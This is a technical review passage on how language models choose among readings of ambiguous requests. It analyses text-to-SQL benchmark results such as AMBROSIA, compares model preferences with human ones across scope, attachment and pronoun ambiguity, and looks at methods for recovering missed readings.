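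The paper also tested a method that picks three queries from the 200, favouring ones that are probable and different from one another. These three covered only about half of the valid readings found among the 200. So even when a second reading appears among many samples, a program without the gold queries may not be able to pick it out.

Raising the temperature would make both rare readings and mistakes more common. Suppose one token in a query determines the reading, with a probability of 0.02 for B, and each of 20 routine tokens has a 0.99 chance of being right. At a temperature of 1, the model writes a correct query for B 1.6% of the time. At a temperature of 2, assuming two options per token, B's probability rises to 12.5%, but the chance of getting all 20 routine tokens right falls from 82% to 15%, so correct queries for B make up only 1.8% of outputs. In the experiments with Gemma,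 sampling at high temperatures produced malformed SQL that would not run.

A chat user who presses "regenerate" a few times will probably get the same reading in different words. That repetition is weak evidence that the request has only one meaning, or that the model can produce only one. To have a 95% chance of seeing a reading at least once, a tester needs 14 samples if the reading has a 20% chance of appearing per sample, and 149 if it has a 2% chance. No number of samples will reveal a reading that the service's settings exclude. When a service doesn't disclose those settings, repeated sampling can estimate what its users receive, but not how close the model came to producing the other reading.

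## Prompting and beam search compared on three types of ambiguity

Saparina and Lapata tested prompting and beam search on the same questions when they introduced AMBROSIA in 2024. Their results for Llama 3 70B are the main evidence on whether a model's preferred reading depends on the method. The models are now old, but the newer AMBROSIA results in the previous sections measure how many readings a model finds, not which one it favours.

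### Models and settings

They tested four open models (OpenChat 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and CodeLlama 70B, which Meta trained to write code) and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The OpenAI models have results only for the Prompt method, presumably because OpenAI did not offer the access that beam search needs.

For the Prompt method, Saparina and Lapata averaged five runs of each open model but ran OpenAI's models only once. For the Beam method, they ran each open model once with a beam width of 5 and counted all five outputs. They set aside 10% of AMBROSIA for worked examples, which leaves about 1,150 ambiguous questions.

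Both methods gave the models every row of the database. This made the task easier than most real ones, where the data may be too large or too private to show. In *Probing Ambiguity*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's recall on a mixture of ambiguous and unambiguous AMBROSIA questions fell from 69.7% to 61.0% when it was given only the structure of the tables.

### How many readings the models found

Where the table gives two figures, the first is for Prompt and the second for Beam. It gives precision only for Prompt, because Beam always returns five queries, however many are needed.

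| Model | Recall, ambiguous | Recall, unambiguous | Full coverage | Precision, ambiguous | Precision, unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 7B | 15.5% / 14.7% | 36.8% / 37.9% | 0.2% / 1.1% | 24.7% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.0% / 19.9% | 45.4% / 48.6% | 0.1% / 1.7% | 30.2% | 37.9% |
| CodeLlama 70B | 17.9% / 25.4% | 44.1% / 56.2% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 34.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 30.7% / 28.0% | 64.5% / 65.5% | 1.9% / 1.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
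| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.7% | 61.6% | 0.5% | 40.2% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o | 27.1% | 63.4% | 0.4% | 51.1% | 59.6% |

Neither method is better for every model. Llama 3 70B found more readings with Prompt, while CodeLlama 70B did much better with Beam. But with Beam, CodeLlama's recall rose even more on unambiguous questions than on ambiguous ones, and its full coverage did not change, so Beam seems to have helped it write correct SQL rather than find second readings. With Prompt, CodeLlama's scores varied by 4 to 5 percentage points between runs, compared with about 1 point for the other open models.

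Almost all of these recall figures are what we would expect from models that give one reading per question. AMBROSIA has 2,965 gold readings for 1,277 ambiguous questions, or 2.32 per question. If a model gave one reading of each question, and was as accurate as it is on unambiguous questions, its recall would be:

Expected recall = recall on unambiguous questions / 2.32

The predicted score for Llama 3 70B with Beam is 28.2%, and the actual score was 28.0%. For GPT-4o, the prediction is 27.3%, and the actual score was 27.1%. Nine of the ten results in the table are within 2 points of the prediction. The exception is Llama 3 70B with Prompt, which scored 30.7% against a predicted 27.8%.

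The breakdown by type of ambiguity, which Saparina and Lapata give only for Llama 3 70B, shows where those 3 extra points came from.

| Type | Method | Recall, ambiguous | Recall, unambiguous | Precision, ambiguous | Precision, unambiguous | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Prompt | 41.5% | 90.4% | 52.7% | 66.4% | 2.9% |
| | Beam | 41.6% | 91.8% | – | – | 1.1% |
| Attachment | Prompt | 12.7% | 24.0% | 13.7% | 13.4% | 0.3% |
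| | Beam | 10.3% | 22.2% | – | – | 0.0% |
| Vagueness | Prompt | 35.6% | 69.4% | 56.7% | 56.4% | 4.6% |
| | Beam | 25.8% | 69.1% | – | – | 0.3% |

Finding one reading per question would give a recall of about 45% on scope, 12% on attachment and 23% on vagueness. With Prompt, the model's recall was slightly lower than that on scope and about the same on attachment, but it was higher on vagueness, at 35.6%. Vague questions are also the ones where a model can often get a second reading by replacing one table name with another.

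The two tables are inconsistent. Llama 3 70B's overall full coverage with Beam is 1.4%, which is higher than its figure for any of the three types, and an average can't be higher than every value in it. The breakdown by type implies that the model covered every reading of about 31 questions with Prompt and 6 with Beam, while the overall figures imply 22 and 16. Prompt does better in both tables, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

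### Which readings Llama 3 70B favoured

Saparina and Lapata also counted which readings Llama 3 70B gave, using only the questions for which it wrote at least one correct query. For vagueness, they used only the questions with three readings. They labeled an answer "component" if it names just the bank or just the branch, and "full" if it names both.

| Favoured reading | Equal split | Prompt | Beam |
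|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: distributive | 50% | 83.5% | 81.4% |
| Attachment: high | 50% | 98.2% | 97.3% |
| Vagueness: single component | 67% | 83.5% | 74.3% |

The model favored the same readings with both methods, but Saparina and Lapata conclude that "the Prompt method leads to more biased predictions compared to Beam". This is surprising, because beam search tends to fill its five places with versions of the most probable reading, while an instruction to write every reading should make the outputs more varied.

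For vagueness, an equal split would give 67%. Beam search gives 74.3%, a mild skew of about 7 points, while prompting gives 83.5%, about 17 points above an equal split.

### How many questions are behind each share

Saparina and Lapata don't report how many questions these shares are based on, but we can estimate it from the recall figures. If the 10% they set aside was spread evenly over the three types, about 451 scope questions, 326 attachment questions and 370 vague questions with three readings remained.

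For questions with two readings, the proportion with at least one valid answer is 2 × recall − full coverage. For attachment ambiguity with Prompt, this is about 25%, or 82 questions.

For questions with three readings, recall gives only a range for the number of questions with a valid answer. With Prompt, Llama 3 70B found an average of 3 × 0.356 = 1.07 readings per vague question. It might have found one reading of nearly every question or two readings of about half of them, so the number with a valid answer could be anywhere from about 190 to 360.

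All the question counts in the next table are estimates. The 95% Wilson intervals use the lower count where there is a range.

| Type | Method | Questions with a valid answer | Share of favoured reading | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Prompt | 360 | 83.5% | 79–87% |
| | Beam | 370 | 81.4% | 77–85% |
| Attachment | Prompt | 82 | 98.2% | 93–100% |
| | Beam | 67 | 97.3% | 90–99% |
| Vagueness | Prompt | 190–360 | 83.5% | 78–88% |
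| | Beam | 145–285 | 74.3% | 67–81% |

The attachment results do not support the claim that Prompt is more biased. The low reading accounts for about 1.5 answers with Prompt (averaged over five runs) and about 1.8 with Beam, a difference of less than one answer.

Prompting and beam search differ by 2.1 points on scope ambiguity, or about eight questions. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance if the two sets of answers were independent. But both methods used the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might detect a smaller difference, though it would require the individual results.

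Only vagueness shows a sizeable gap, 9.2 points. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, even with the smallest estimates of the number of questions. But the lower end of Beam's interval is about 67%, so the model may have had almost no preference for naming a single component with that method.

### Questions for which the model found several readings

Saparina and Lapata don't explain how they counted a question when the model found more than one of its readings, which also affects the shares. The two columns for each type add up to 100%, so they either counted each reading separately or put each question into one group. When the model wrote separate queries for managing editors and copy editors, they labelled the answer "Component", but they could have counted it once or twice.

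If each reading is counted separately, a scope question with both readings adds one to each side and pulls the distributive share towards 50%. Prompt produced more of these questions than Beam did. Without them, the distributive share would be about 86% for Prompt and 82% for Beam. The gap would grow from 2 points to 4, so the choice of counting rule affects this result about as much as the choice of method.

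For vagueness, separate counting would change what the gap means. We can multiply the shares by the number of readings found to estimate how often each kind of answer appeared per 100 questions:

| Readings found per 100 vague questions | Prompt | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| A single component | 89 | 58 |
| Both components together | 18 | 20 |

The model gave the "both" reading almost as often with Prompt as with Beam. The single-component share rose mainly because the model found many more single-component readings, as when it wrote separate queries for the two kinds of editor.

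Suppose a model names only the bank for half of the questions and gives the "both" reading for the rest. Its single-component share is 50%. If it then adds a second query for the branch whenever it has named only the bank, the share rises to 67%. This increase could look like bias, even though the model now covers more readings and gives the "both" reading as often as before.

If each reading was counted separately, the largest gap in the comparison may mostly reflect better coverage. If each question was counted once, Prompt may really have made the "both" reading less common, but the published figures are not enough to check. A tester could avoid this problem by reporting how many questions received each combination of readings, such as the bank only, the branch only, or the two in separate queries.

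### What the model was able to write

Llama 3 70B's recall on unambiguous attachment questions was only 22–24%, so its preference for the high reading comes from a small part of the test, which may be unrepresentative. AMBROSIA's attachment questions use four database layouts, and the layout affects which reading is easier to write. When the two kinds of thing are in separate tables, as with the screenwriters and editors, the query for the low reading is the simpler one because it leaves out a condition. When they share a table, the high reading is simpler. *Probing Ambiguity* quotes a question about lobbies and terraces that can accommodate 500 people, where the conditions for the two readings would be:

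- High: `type IN ('Lobby', 'Terrace') AND size = 500`
- Low: `type = 'Lobby' OR (type = 'Terrace' AND size = 500)`

Saparina and Lapata say that attachment questions often need the SQL keyword UNION, which combines the results of two queries, and that Llama often left it out. If most of Llama's valid answers came from single-table layouts, which don't need a UNION, the 98% share might partly reflect how easy the high query is to write. Separate results for each layout would show whether it does.

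With Prompt, the model gave both readings of ambiguous scope questions only 2.9% of the time, and a lack of ability can't explain this. It answered 90.4% of the unambiguous versions correctly, so even if it never failed both versions of the same question, it must have answered both correctly for at least 81% of the questions. For attachment questions, the same calculation gives a minimum of zero, so the model might not have been able to write both queries for any of them.

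A later experiment in *Disambiguate First Parse Later* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) gives a rough ceiling for the whole test set. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open coding model, received the human-written versions of each reading. It wrote correct queries for all of a question's readings only 49.0% of the time, and for at least one reading 75.2% of the time. A model that wrote SQL about that well would score far below 100% even if it detected every ambiguity and had no preference among the readings.

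Within each type of ambiguity, Llama 3 70B's recall on unambiguous questions differed by less than 2 points between prompting and beam search. A general improvement in its SQL is therefore unlikely to explain the gap on vague questions. The methods could still have helped with one reading more than the other, which these averages would not show.

### Separating the instruction from the decoding

Even a reliable gap between Prompt and Beam would not show what caused it, because the methods differ in several ways at once:

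- **Instruction:** Prompt tells the model that questions may be ambiguous and asks for every reading. Beam doesn't mention ambiguity.
- **Temperature:** The open models ran at 0.5 with Prompt and at 0 with Beam.
- **Decoding:** Prompt samples one reply, in which each query can depend on the ones before it. Beam takes five alternative replies from a search.
- **Number of queries:** Llama 3 70B wrote an average of 2.4 different queries per ambiguous question with Prompt, but Beam always returned five.

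Saparina and Lapata also used different software for the two methods with the Llama models, which could have introduced small differences of its own.

A crossed design would separate these causes by testing every instruction with every decoding method. The table shows one such design and marks the combinations that Saparina and Lapata tested.

| Decoding | Ordinary instruction | Ambiguity mentioned, one query requested | Ambiguity mentioned, every reading requested |
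|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (temperature 0) | | | Prompt, OpenAI's models |
| Sampling at 0.5 | | | Prompt, open models |
| Beam search, width 5 | Beam, open models | | |

The middle column separates the effect of mentioning ambiguity from the effect of asking for a list. Mentioning ambiguity might change which reading the model gives first, while asking for a list lets it add other readings without changing the first.

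Let S(i, d) be the share of the favoured reading with instruction i and decoding d. The gap that Saparina and Lapata measured is the sum of two effects:

S(every reading, sampling) − S(ordinary, beam) =
[S(every reading, sampling) − S(ordinary, sampling)] + [S(ordinary, sampling) − S(ordinary, beam)]

The first bracket is the effect of the instruction, and the second is the effect of the decoding. For vagueness, they add up to 9.2 points. The instruction might account for all of this or none of it, or the two effects could have opposite signs. If beam search suppresses the less probable readings, the second bracket is negative, and the instruction must have raised the share by more than 9.2 points. Testing the missing combination, an ordinary instruction with sampling, would distinguish these cases.

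Xu and colleagues provide a partial test of this kind, but it measures coverage rather than preference. For 55 of their requests, they compared five SQL-only samples with one reply in which the model could explain its assumptions and add alternatives. The five samples included both readings for at most 14 requests with any of the four models, while a single explained reply from Claude Sonnet 5.5 included both for 34. This comparison also changes both the instruction and the number of attempts, but having only one attempt should have put the explained reply at a disadvantage. The instruction therefore seems to matter a great deal for coverage.

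In a full crossed experiment, the tester would have to make the outputs comparable. One score could use only the first query from each combination of prompt and decoding method, to show the model's first choice, and another could use the first five, to show what else the model produces. Combinations that use sampling with an ordinary instruction would need five separate runs to match the beam. Every combination should use the same questions, and each question's unambiguous versions should be decoded the same way as the ambiguous one, so that the tester can correct for the model's ability in each combination.

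The test would also need more questions than AMBROSIA has if the real differences are as small as the one for scope. Suppose 10% of questions change reading between two cells, with a net shift of 2 points towards one reading. A tester would need about 2,000 questions with valid answers in both cells to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift, and AMBROSIA has 501 scope questions. A 9-point shift, like the one for vagueness, would take only about 190 such questions, even if 20% of them changed reading. AMBROSIA's 414 vague questions could therefore be enough for a model that answers at least half of them correctly in both cells.

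## Whether models prefer the readings people prefer

A model's uneven split between readings is a fault only if it also differs from what people mean. AMBROSIA has no data on what people mean, so the comparison has to use sentences from outside AMBROSIA, most of which are statements rather than requests.

### Scope

In a sentence with both "every" and "a", the surface reading gives wider scope to whichever word comes first, and the inverse reading gives it to the second. On the surface reading of "Every child climbed a tree", each child may have climbed a different tree, while on the inverse reading they all climbed the same one. "A child climbed every tree" means that a single child climbed all the trees on the surface reading, but the inverse reading allows a different child for each tree. English speakers generally prefer surface readings, which children also learn earlier.

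Kamath, Schuster and colleagues (2024), in *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models*, gave models an ambiguous sentence and two statements that each spelled out one reading, then compared the models' choices with people's. They tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and some agreed with people's preferred reading more than 90% of the time. Fang and colleagues describe this result as a preference for inverse readings, but they also say it agrees with their own results for "Every child climbed a tree", where most models preferred the surface reading. The 90% figure doesn't show which reading the models preferred, because it measures agreement with people whichever reading they prefer. It is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If people preferred the surface reading for 80% of the sentences, a model that always chose it would score 80%.

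Fang and colleagues tested seven older models on 60 English sentences, 30 of each form, and on their Chinese translations. The table shows the average surprisal of the English sentences after a story that fits each reading. The lower figure in each pair marks the reading the model prefers.

| Model | "Every child climbed a tree": surface / inverse | "A child climbed every tree": surface / inverse |
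|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1.6 / 1.8 | 2.6 / 2.6 |
| BERT-large | 1.4 / 1.7 | 2.5 / 2.6 |
| DistilGPT2 | 3.5 / 4.0 | 4.7 / 4.4 |
| GPT-2, English | 3.4 / 3.8 | 4.6 / 4.3 |
| GPT-2, Chinese | 3.9 / 4.0 | 4.2 / 4.2 |
| Llama 7B, English | 3.1 / 3.4 | 4.4 / 4.0 |
| Llama 7B, Chinese | 3.2 / 3.6 | 4.3 / 4.0 |

For "Every child climbed a tree", six of the seven models significantly preferred the surface reading, as people do. For "A child climbed every tree", four significantly preferred the inverse reading and none significantly preferred the surface one. People prefer the surface reading of this sentence too, by a wider margin than for the first.

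In most of the results, the models favour the story with different trees or different children, which gives "every" the wider scope wherever it appears in the sentence. This preference resembles the skew towards distributive readings on AMBROSIA's scope questions. The evidence suggests that the same preference could make a model agree with people on one word order and disagree with them on the other.

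There is a logical problem with such tests, however. If all the children climbed the same tree, then every child climbed a tree, so the inverse reading entails the surface one:

∃y ∀x climbed(x, y) ⇒ ∀x ∃y climbed(x, y)

Someone who accepts the sentence after the story about one tree may therefore have only the surface reading in mind. For "A child climbed every tree", the surface reading instead entails the inverse reading, because if one child climbed all the trees, then each tree was climbed by at least one child.

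| Sentence | Story with one tree or one child | Story with different trees or children |
|---|---|---|
| Every child climbed a tree | True on both readings | True only on the surface reading |
| A child climbed every tree | True on both readings | True only on the inverse reading |

Only the stories in the last column can show that someone has a particular reading. This may partly explain why people seem to accept inverse readings more easily for "Every child climbed a tree", where they can accept the story without using the inverse reading.

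The entailment can't explain why the models preferred the inverse reading of "A child climbed every tree". That sentence is true on both readings after the story about one child, so truth alone wouldn't make it less probable there. The models may really have favoured the inverse reading, or the wording of the stories may have affected the scores. One sample story for "Every child climbed a tree" ends with "Every child climbed a tree and successfully completed the game".

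Stengel-Eskin and colleagues got a different result with AmP. Their 80 human-judged sentences include 20 of each type of ambiguity except conjunctions, whose readings were hard to paraphrase fluently. The three people who judged each sentence agreed on 42 and disagreed on 38. If a share p of readers preferred the more popular reading of each sentence, the chance that all three agreed would be:

p³ + (1 − p)³

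Setting this equal to 42/80 gives a p of about 0.8. The annotators therefore had clear preferences, though far from unanimous ones.

For both kinds of scope sentence, people tended to choose the surface reading, which allows different dogs in "every cow saw a dog" and requires a single cow in "a cow saw every dog". Codegen 16B also tended to choose it for both. The models in the tree experiment did not, but the two tests involve different tasks. In AmP, the surface formula puts "for every" and "there is" in the same order as the English words, so a model that translates from left to right will produce it without comparing the two meanings. Agreement with people on AmP's scope sentences is therefore weaker evidence of human-like interpretation than it appears.

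### The same sentences in Chinese

Many linguists hold that Mandarin allows only surface readings of these sentences. Experiments suggest the rule is less strict, but in the ratings Fang and colleagues used, inverse readings were still less acceptable in Chinese than in English. A model that had learned how each language works should show the same difference.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the two BERT models came closest to this pattern, because inverse readings had a lower surprisal in English than in Chinese, but surface readings did too. For "Every child climbed a tree", BERT-base's surprisal for the surface reading was 1.6 in English and 3.7 in Chinese. BERT learned mainly from English text, so all the Chinese sentences were probably harder for it to predict. In Chinese, BERT-large preferred the inverse reading of both sentence forms, the opposite of what Chinese speakers do.

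A better test is the gap between the two readings within each language. For "Every child climbed a tree", the surface reading's advantage was smaller in Chinese than in English for all seven models, although the human ratings suggest it should be larger. The experiment therefore offers little evidence that the models had learned how people's preferences differ between the two languages. It doesn't prove that they had learned the opposite difference, because the gaps are small and surprisal isn't on the same scale in both languages.

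Fang and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025. It chose the surface reading for 96.7% of the Chinese sentences and just over 73% of the English ones. People also choose that reading more often in Chinese than in English. R1 chose it for 58 of the 60 Chinese sentences, so it must have done so for at least 28 of the 30 sentences like "A child climbed every tree", unlike most of the older models. However, Fang and colleagues asked R1 to state a probability as a number instead of reading its probabilities directly, so the improvement could come from the newer model or the change of method.

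### Attachment

People's attachment preferences depend heavily on the words in the sentence. In AmP's human study, people had no overall preference for either attachment, but they had strong preferences for individual sentences. With verbs of seeing, as in "saw the man with the telescope", they tended to choose the high reading, in which the telescope is the instrument. With verbs of handling, as in "picked up ... with the mittens", they tended to choose the low reading, in which the mittens belong to whoever was picked up.

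Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that Codegen 16B's probabilities generally leaned the same way as people's choices on every ambiguity type except attachment. The model gave most of the attachment sentences the same extreme probability, whatever the words, while people's preferences reverse from one verb to another.

World knowledge can settle an attachment that the grammar leaves open, as with spaghetti and meatballs. *Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compares "The man saw the woman with the telescope" with "The man saw the woman with the dress", where the dress must belong with the woman because it can't be used for seeing. The paper also cites reading-time experiments in which people initially lean towards the high reading and slow down when the meaning rules it out, as with the dress. These findings are compatible with the AmP results because reading times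 reflect the first analysis a reader tries, while AmP's annotators could think about the whole sentence before choosing.

Karamolegkou and colleagues altered eight sentences with attachment ambiguities to produce nearly 1,100 variants. Some kept both readings plausible, for example by replacing a telescope with binoculars, and others ruled one out by replacing it with a book. They asked four small open models whether each sentence was ambiguous. Average accuracy was only 36–53%, and the highest-scoring model labelled almost every sentence ambiguous. The study tested only whether models detect ambiguity, so it can't show whether they share the human tendency towards high attachment.

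They also asked models for the possible readings of 120 sentences. Some models described the original sentence, "the man saw the woman with the telescope", even though the noun had changed. A model that appears to interpret that sentence as people do may partly be recalling a textbook example. Tests of attachment preference should therefore use unfamiliar sentences.

The models may have had the relevant knowledge. A simple classifier trained on their internal activations distinguished ambiguous from unambiguous variants of the telescope sentence with at least 90% accuracy. The variants differ mostly in their final noun, so the classifier may have learned only which nouns name optical devices. But a reader needs that distinction to recognize that the sentence is ambiguous with a telescope and not with a dress, and the models made poor use of it in their answers.

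### Pronouns

For sentences like "Mary saw the woman and she smiled", AmP's annotators tended to read "she" as the subject, Mary. Codegen 16B also favored the subject overall, but its preference varied more from sentence to sentence than it did for scope or attachment. Its probabilities for individual sentences were still fairly extreme, so it gave nearly all the probability to the subject in some sentences and to the other person in others.

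In *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2025) tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Earlier experiments found that people are more likely to continue with "they" after a sentence about a waiter and a waitress than after one about a waiter and a customer, presumably because the first pair are more likely to be doing the same thing. All three models showed the same pattern. For example, Qwen2.5 gave "they" an average probability of 15.1% after pairs with similar roles and 7.5% after pairs with different ones.

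The models matched people's preference less often when the sentence did not name the thing that people prefer. After "The engineer attached the engine to the boxcar and sent it", people tend to take "it" to mean the train formed by joining the two. When Dang and colleagues offered the engine, the boxcar, the train and "any of the above" as answers, the models generally chose the first object, the engine. Aya Expanse chose the combined object for 37.3% of such sentences, and Qwen2.5 for 22%.

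The result depends on the method. Dang and colleagues also removed the pronoun and measured which noun the models would write after "sent the". Two of the three models gave the combined object a higher average probability than either part. This test favoured the combined object, because the researchers had kept only sentences where it was among a model's 15 most probable next words. Even so, the models seem more likely to treat the train as the thing being sent when they continue the sentence than when they answer a question about it.

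The paper also reports that the models' preference for "it" over "them" was stronger after "detached" than after "attached", the reverse of the human pattern. But for two of the models, the reported probabilities are identical to those for another experiment that used different sentences. At least one set was probably copied by mistake, so this result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

### Average agreement and sentence-by-sentence agreement

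A model can match people's average preference for a type of ambiguity and still misread many of the sentences. Let hᵢ be the share of people who choose the high reading of sentence i, and mᵢ the probability that the model chooses it. The chance that the model agrees with a randomly chosen person, averaged over N sentences, is:

Agreement = (1 / N) × Σ ( mᵢhᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)(1 − hᵢ) )

Suppose that half the sentences are about telescopes and 90% of people choose the high reading, while the other half are about gloves and 90% choose the low one. People then choose the high reading 50% of the time overall. Three imaginary models would compare as follows:

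| Model | High reading, telescopes | High reading, gloves | Overall share of high | Agreement with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always high | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Follows the words | 100% | 0% | 50% | 90% |

The second and third models both match the human average exactly, but the second agrees with people no more often than the first, which does not follow the human pattern at all. An assistant needs the third kind of agreement, because matching the average across other people's requests does not help a user whose own request is misread.

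Fang and colleagues compared the distributions of model surprisals and human ratings. They calculated similarity separately for each reading, so a model can score well on both and still rank them in the opposite order from people. Most scores were above 0.7, which the researchers describe as generally good. For "A child climbed every tree", the models overall came closest to native English speakers, even though the models mostly preferred the inverse reading and the speakers preferred the surface one.

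Codegen dates from 2022, and more recent models do respond to individual words. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* tested four Qwen models, all trained to follow instructions, by having them translate ambiguous Chinese phrases into English. The table shows how often the models gave each of the two main readings. The remaining translations were unclear or poor, or followed another reading.

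| Reading of the phrase | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weak receive help | 78% | 92% | 70% | 42% |
| The weak give help | 6% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| The old man receives help | 0% | 0% | 22% | 100% |
| The old man gives help | 100% | 100% | 74% | 0% |
| The cat that protects its owner | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Protect the owner's cat | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

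The first two phrases have the same structure and verb, but changing "the weak" to "that old man" reversed the preference of three models. The paper attributes the first result to people writing about helping the weak far more often than about the weak helping others. This preference could well match what a Chinese speaker would assume.

The paper did not measure which readings people prefer, but the phrase about the cat shows that the models can't all match people's preferences. Two models always translated it one way, and the other two always translated it the other way. If most Chinese speakers prefer one reading, two of the models chose the less popular one every time. If speakers are evenly divided, all four models are far too one-sided. To agree with people, a model therefore has to be sensitive to the words and also respond to them as people do.

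A model can also prefer the same reading as people, but not to the same degree. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) studied garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards one analysis and then rule it out, in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* In "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef", most readers first assume that the girl was feeding the lamb, and have to realise at "was" that someone had fed lamb to her. In an earlier experiment with 2,000 people, readers took more than 300 milliseconds longer to read "was" and the next two words than when the sentence began "The girl who was fed the lamb".

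GPT-2 also assigned those words a lower probability in the ambiguous version, which raised their surprisal by about 4 bits. It therefore favours the same first reading as people, but its surprisal greatly underestimates how much trouble the other reading causes them. In ordinary sentences, each extra bit goes with about 2 milliseconds of extra reading time, so the predicted delay is about 8 milliseconds, while the measured delay was nearly 40 times as long.

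People may slow down more than models predict because they commit to one analysis while models keep several open. Timkey and colleagues tested this with models that build explicit grammatical analyses of a sentence, using a form of beam search to keep between 1 and 1,000 analyses at a time. Keeping only a few analyses increased the predicted delay, but the delay was still far too small, even when the researchers removed every analysis that fitted the correct reading. People may reanalyse the sentence in a separate step that surprisal doesn't capture. The shortfall is therefore not evidence that models have a weaker preference for their first reading than people do, and reading times are a poor way to check how strong a model's preference is.

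The strength of a preference matters because an assistant should treat a request that 95% of people read one way differently from one that splits them 60 to 40. Neither Codegen's extreme probabilities nor three annotators per sentence would distinguish the two cases. Estimating a share of about 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 people per sentence, or about 30,000 judgements for AMBROSIA's 501 scope questions alone.

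## What shifts the preference: examples, added readings and training

If changing a model's prompt or training shifts which reading it chooses, the size of the shift is evidence about where the preference came from. Researchers have shown models examples of each reading, supplied the readings that models leave out, and rewarded models for giving all of them. Only the experiments with examples measured which reading the model then favoured. The others measured how often the model gave every reading, which can increase even if the model always lists the same reading first.

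### Mixed examples in the prompt

Text-to-code systems often retrieve similar examples from a training set and put them in the prompt. If the annotators resolved an ambiguity in different ways, the examples will conflict. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues simulated this with AmP by varying how many of the ten examples in each prompt showed the first reading, from none to all ten. They tested 100 sentences at each of the 11 mixtures, with a new prompt for each sentence and the examples in random order.

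The first figure in each cell is the dataset-level error (FDM), which compares the formulas a model writes with the mixture in its prompt. The second is the item-level error (FIM), which compares the model's forced-choice probabilities with that mixture. Lower is better for both.

| Model | "Every" first | "Every" second | Conjunctions | Pronouns | Attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codegen 350M | 0.19 / 0.05 | 0.36 / 0.06 | 0.60 / 0.06 | 0.62 / 0.16 | 0.76 / 0.08 |
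| Codegen 2B | 0.19 / 0.03 | 0.18 / 0.03 | 0.39 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.10 | 0.51 / 0.09 |
| Codegen 6B | 0.21 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.06 | 0.41 / 0.06 | 0.43 / 0.10 | 0.45 / 0.08 |
| Codegen 16B | 0.20 / 0.03 | 0.21 / 0.03 | 0.27 / 0.06 | 0.38 / 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.08 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.17 / 0.05 | 0.20 / 0.06 | 0.35 / 0.09 | 0.26 / 0.07 | 0.50 / 0.08 |

A model that always followed the majority of its examples would have an FDM of about 0.36, and on scope every model but the smallest did clearly better. A model that copied the reading of the last example would have an FDM near 0, because the order is random, but its FIM would be 0.15 if it were certain each time. The scope FIMs were much lower, at 0.03 to 0.06, so the models' probabilities did shift gradually as the mixture of examples changed.

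Without such examples, the same models had strongly favoured one reading of each scope sentence. Ten examples were enough to override this, so even an extreme preference can be easy to change. Scope preferences may also be the easiest to change, because a model can copy the order of "for every" and "there is" from an example without working out what the sentence means.

The choices followed the examples less closely for the other types, but part of this gap came from errors rather than a persistent preference for one reading. Even when all ten examples showed the same reading, Codegen 2B sometimes failed to write the matching formula for conjunctions, pronouns or attachment.

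Examples seem better at changing which reading a model gives than at making it give both. When Saparina and Lapata showed Llama 3 70B an example AMBROSIA question with a query for each reading, its full coverage rose only from 1.9% to 3.7%. The two experiments used different models and tasks, but the contrast makes sense because in AmP the model only had to copy a reading it had seen, while in AMBROSIA it had to work out a second reading for a new question.

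Xu and colleagues found that each benchmark's creators handle ties and counts the same way in the training and test data. They point out that retrieved examples could skew a model's answers toward that convention, though they did not test this.

### Supplying the missing readings

In *Disambiguate First Parse Later*, Saparina and Lapata accept that a model will list its preferred readings first and train a second model to find the rest. Their system has three steps:

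1. Llama 3.1 8B lists the readings of the question in words. These are its default readings.
2. An infilling model, a fine-tuned copy of the same Llama model, sees the question and the default readings. It either adds the missing ones or replies that the list is complete.
3. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B writes a query for each reading.

Training the infilling model required knowing which readings Llama had missed. It is hard to tell whether two sentences mean the same thing, so the readings were compared by their query results. Qwen wrote a query for each default reading, and its result was checked against those of the gold queries. A gold query whose result had no match marked a missing reading, which the infilling model learned to write in words. The training set had about 5,000 questions made in the same way as AmbiQT's.

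| Full coverage | AmbiQT | AMBROSIA |
|---|---|---|
| Default readings only | 26.0% | 16.9% |
| Llama reviews its own list | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| With infilling | 53.2% | 18.8% |
| Human-written readings | – | 49.0% |

Infilling doubled coverage on AmbiQT, but on AMBROSIA it covered only about 20 more of the roughly 1,000 test questions. The infilling model was trained on questions whose second reading comes from a similar column or table name. This training helps little with scope questions, whose second reading needs a different calculation.

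The pattern reversed when Saparina and Lapata trained the infilling model on AMBROSIA instead. Coverage was 30.5% on AMBROSIA, with a smaller test set of 131 questions, and 30.0% on AmbiQT. The model seems to have learned which readings tend to be missing from a particular kind of question rather than how to look for missing readings in general.

The infilling model also improved lists written by other models. With default readings from Gemma 2 9B, coverage of AmbiQT rose from 17.3% to 55.9%, and with those from Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 25.9% to 48.6%. This may be because the three models leave out similar readings, or because the infilling model writes both readings of most AmbiQT questions whatever list it receives.

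Prompting Llama to correct its own list roughly halved coverage on AmbiQT and cut it by two-thirds on AMBROSIA, because Llama often rejected valid readings as wrong. The default readings therefore don't simply result from too little checking.

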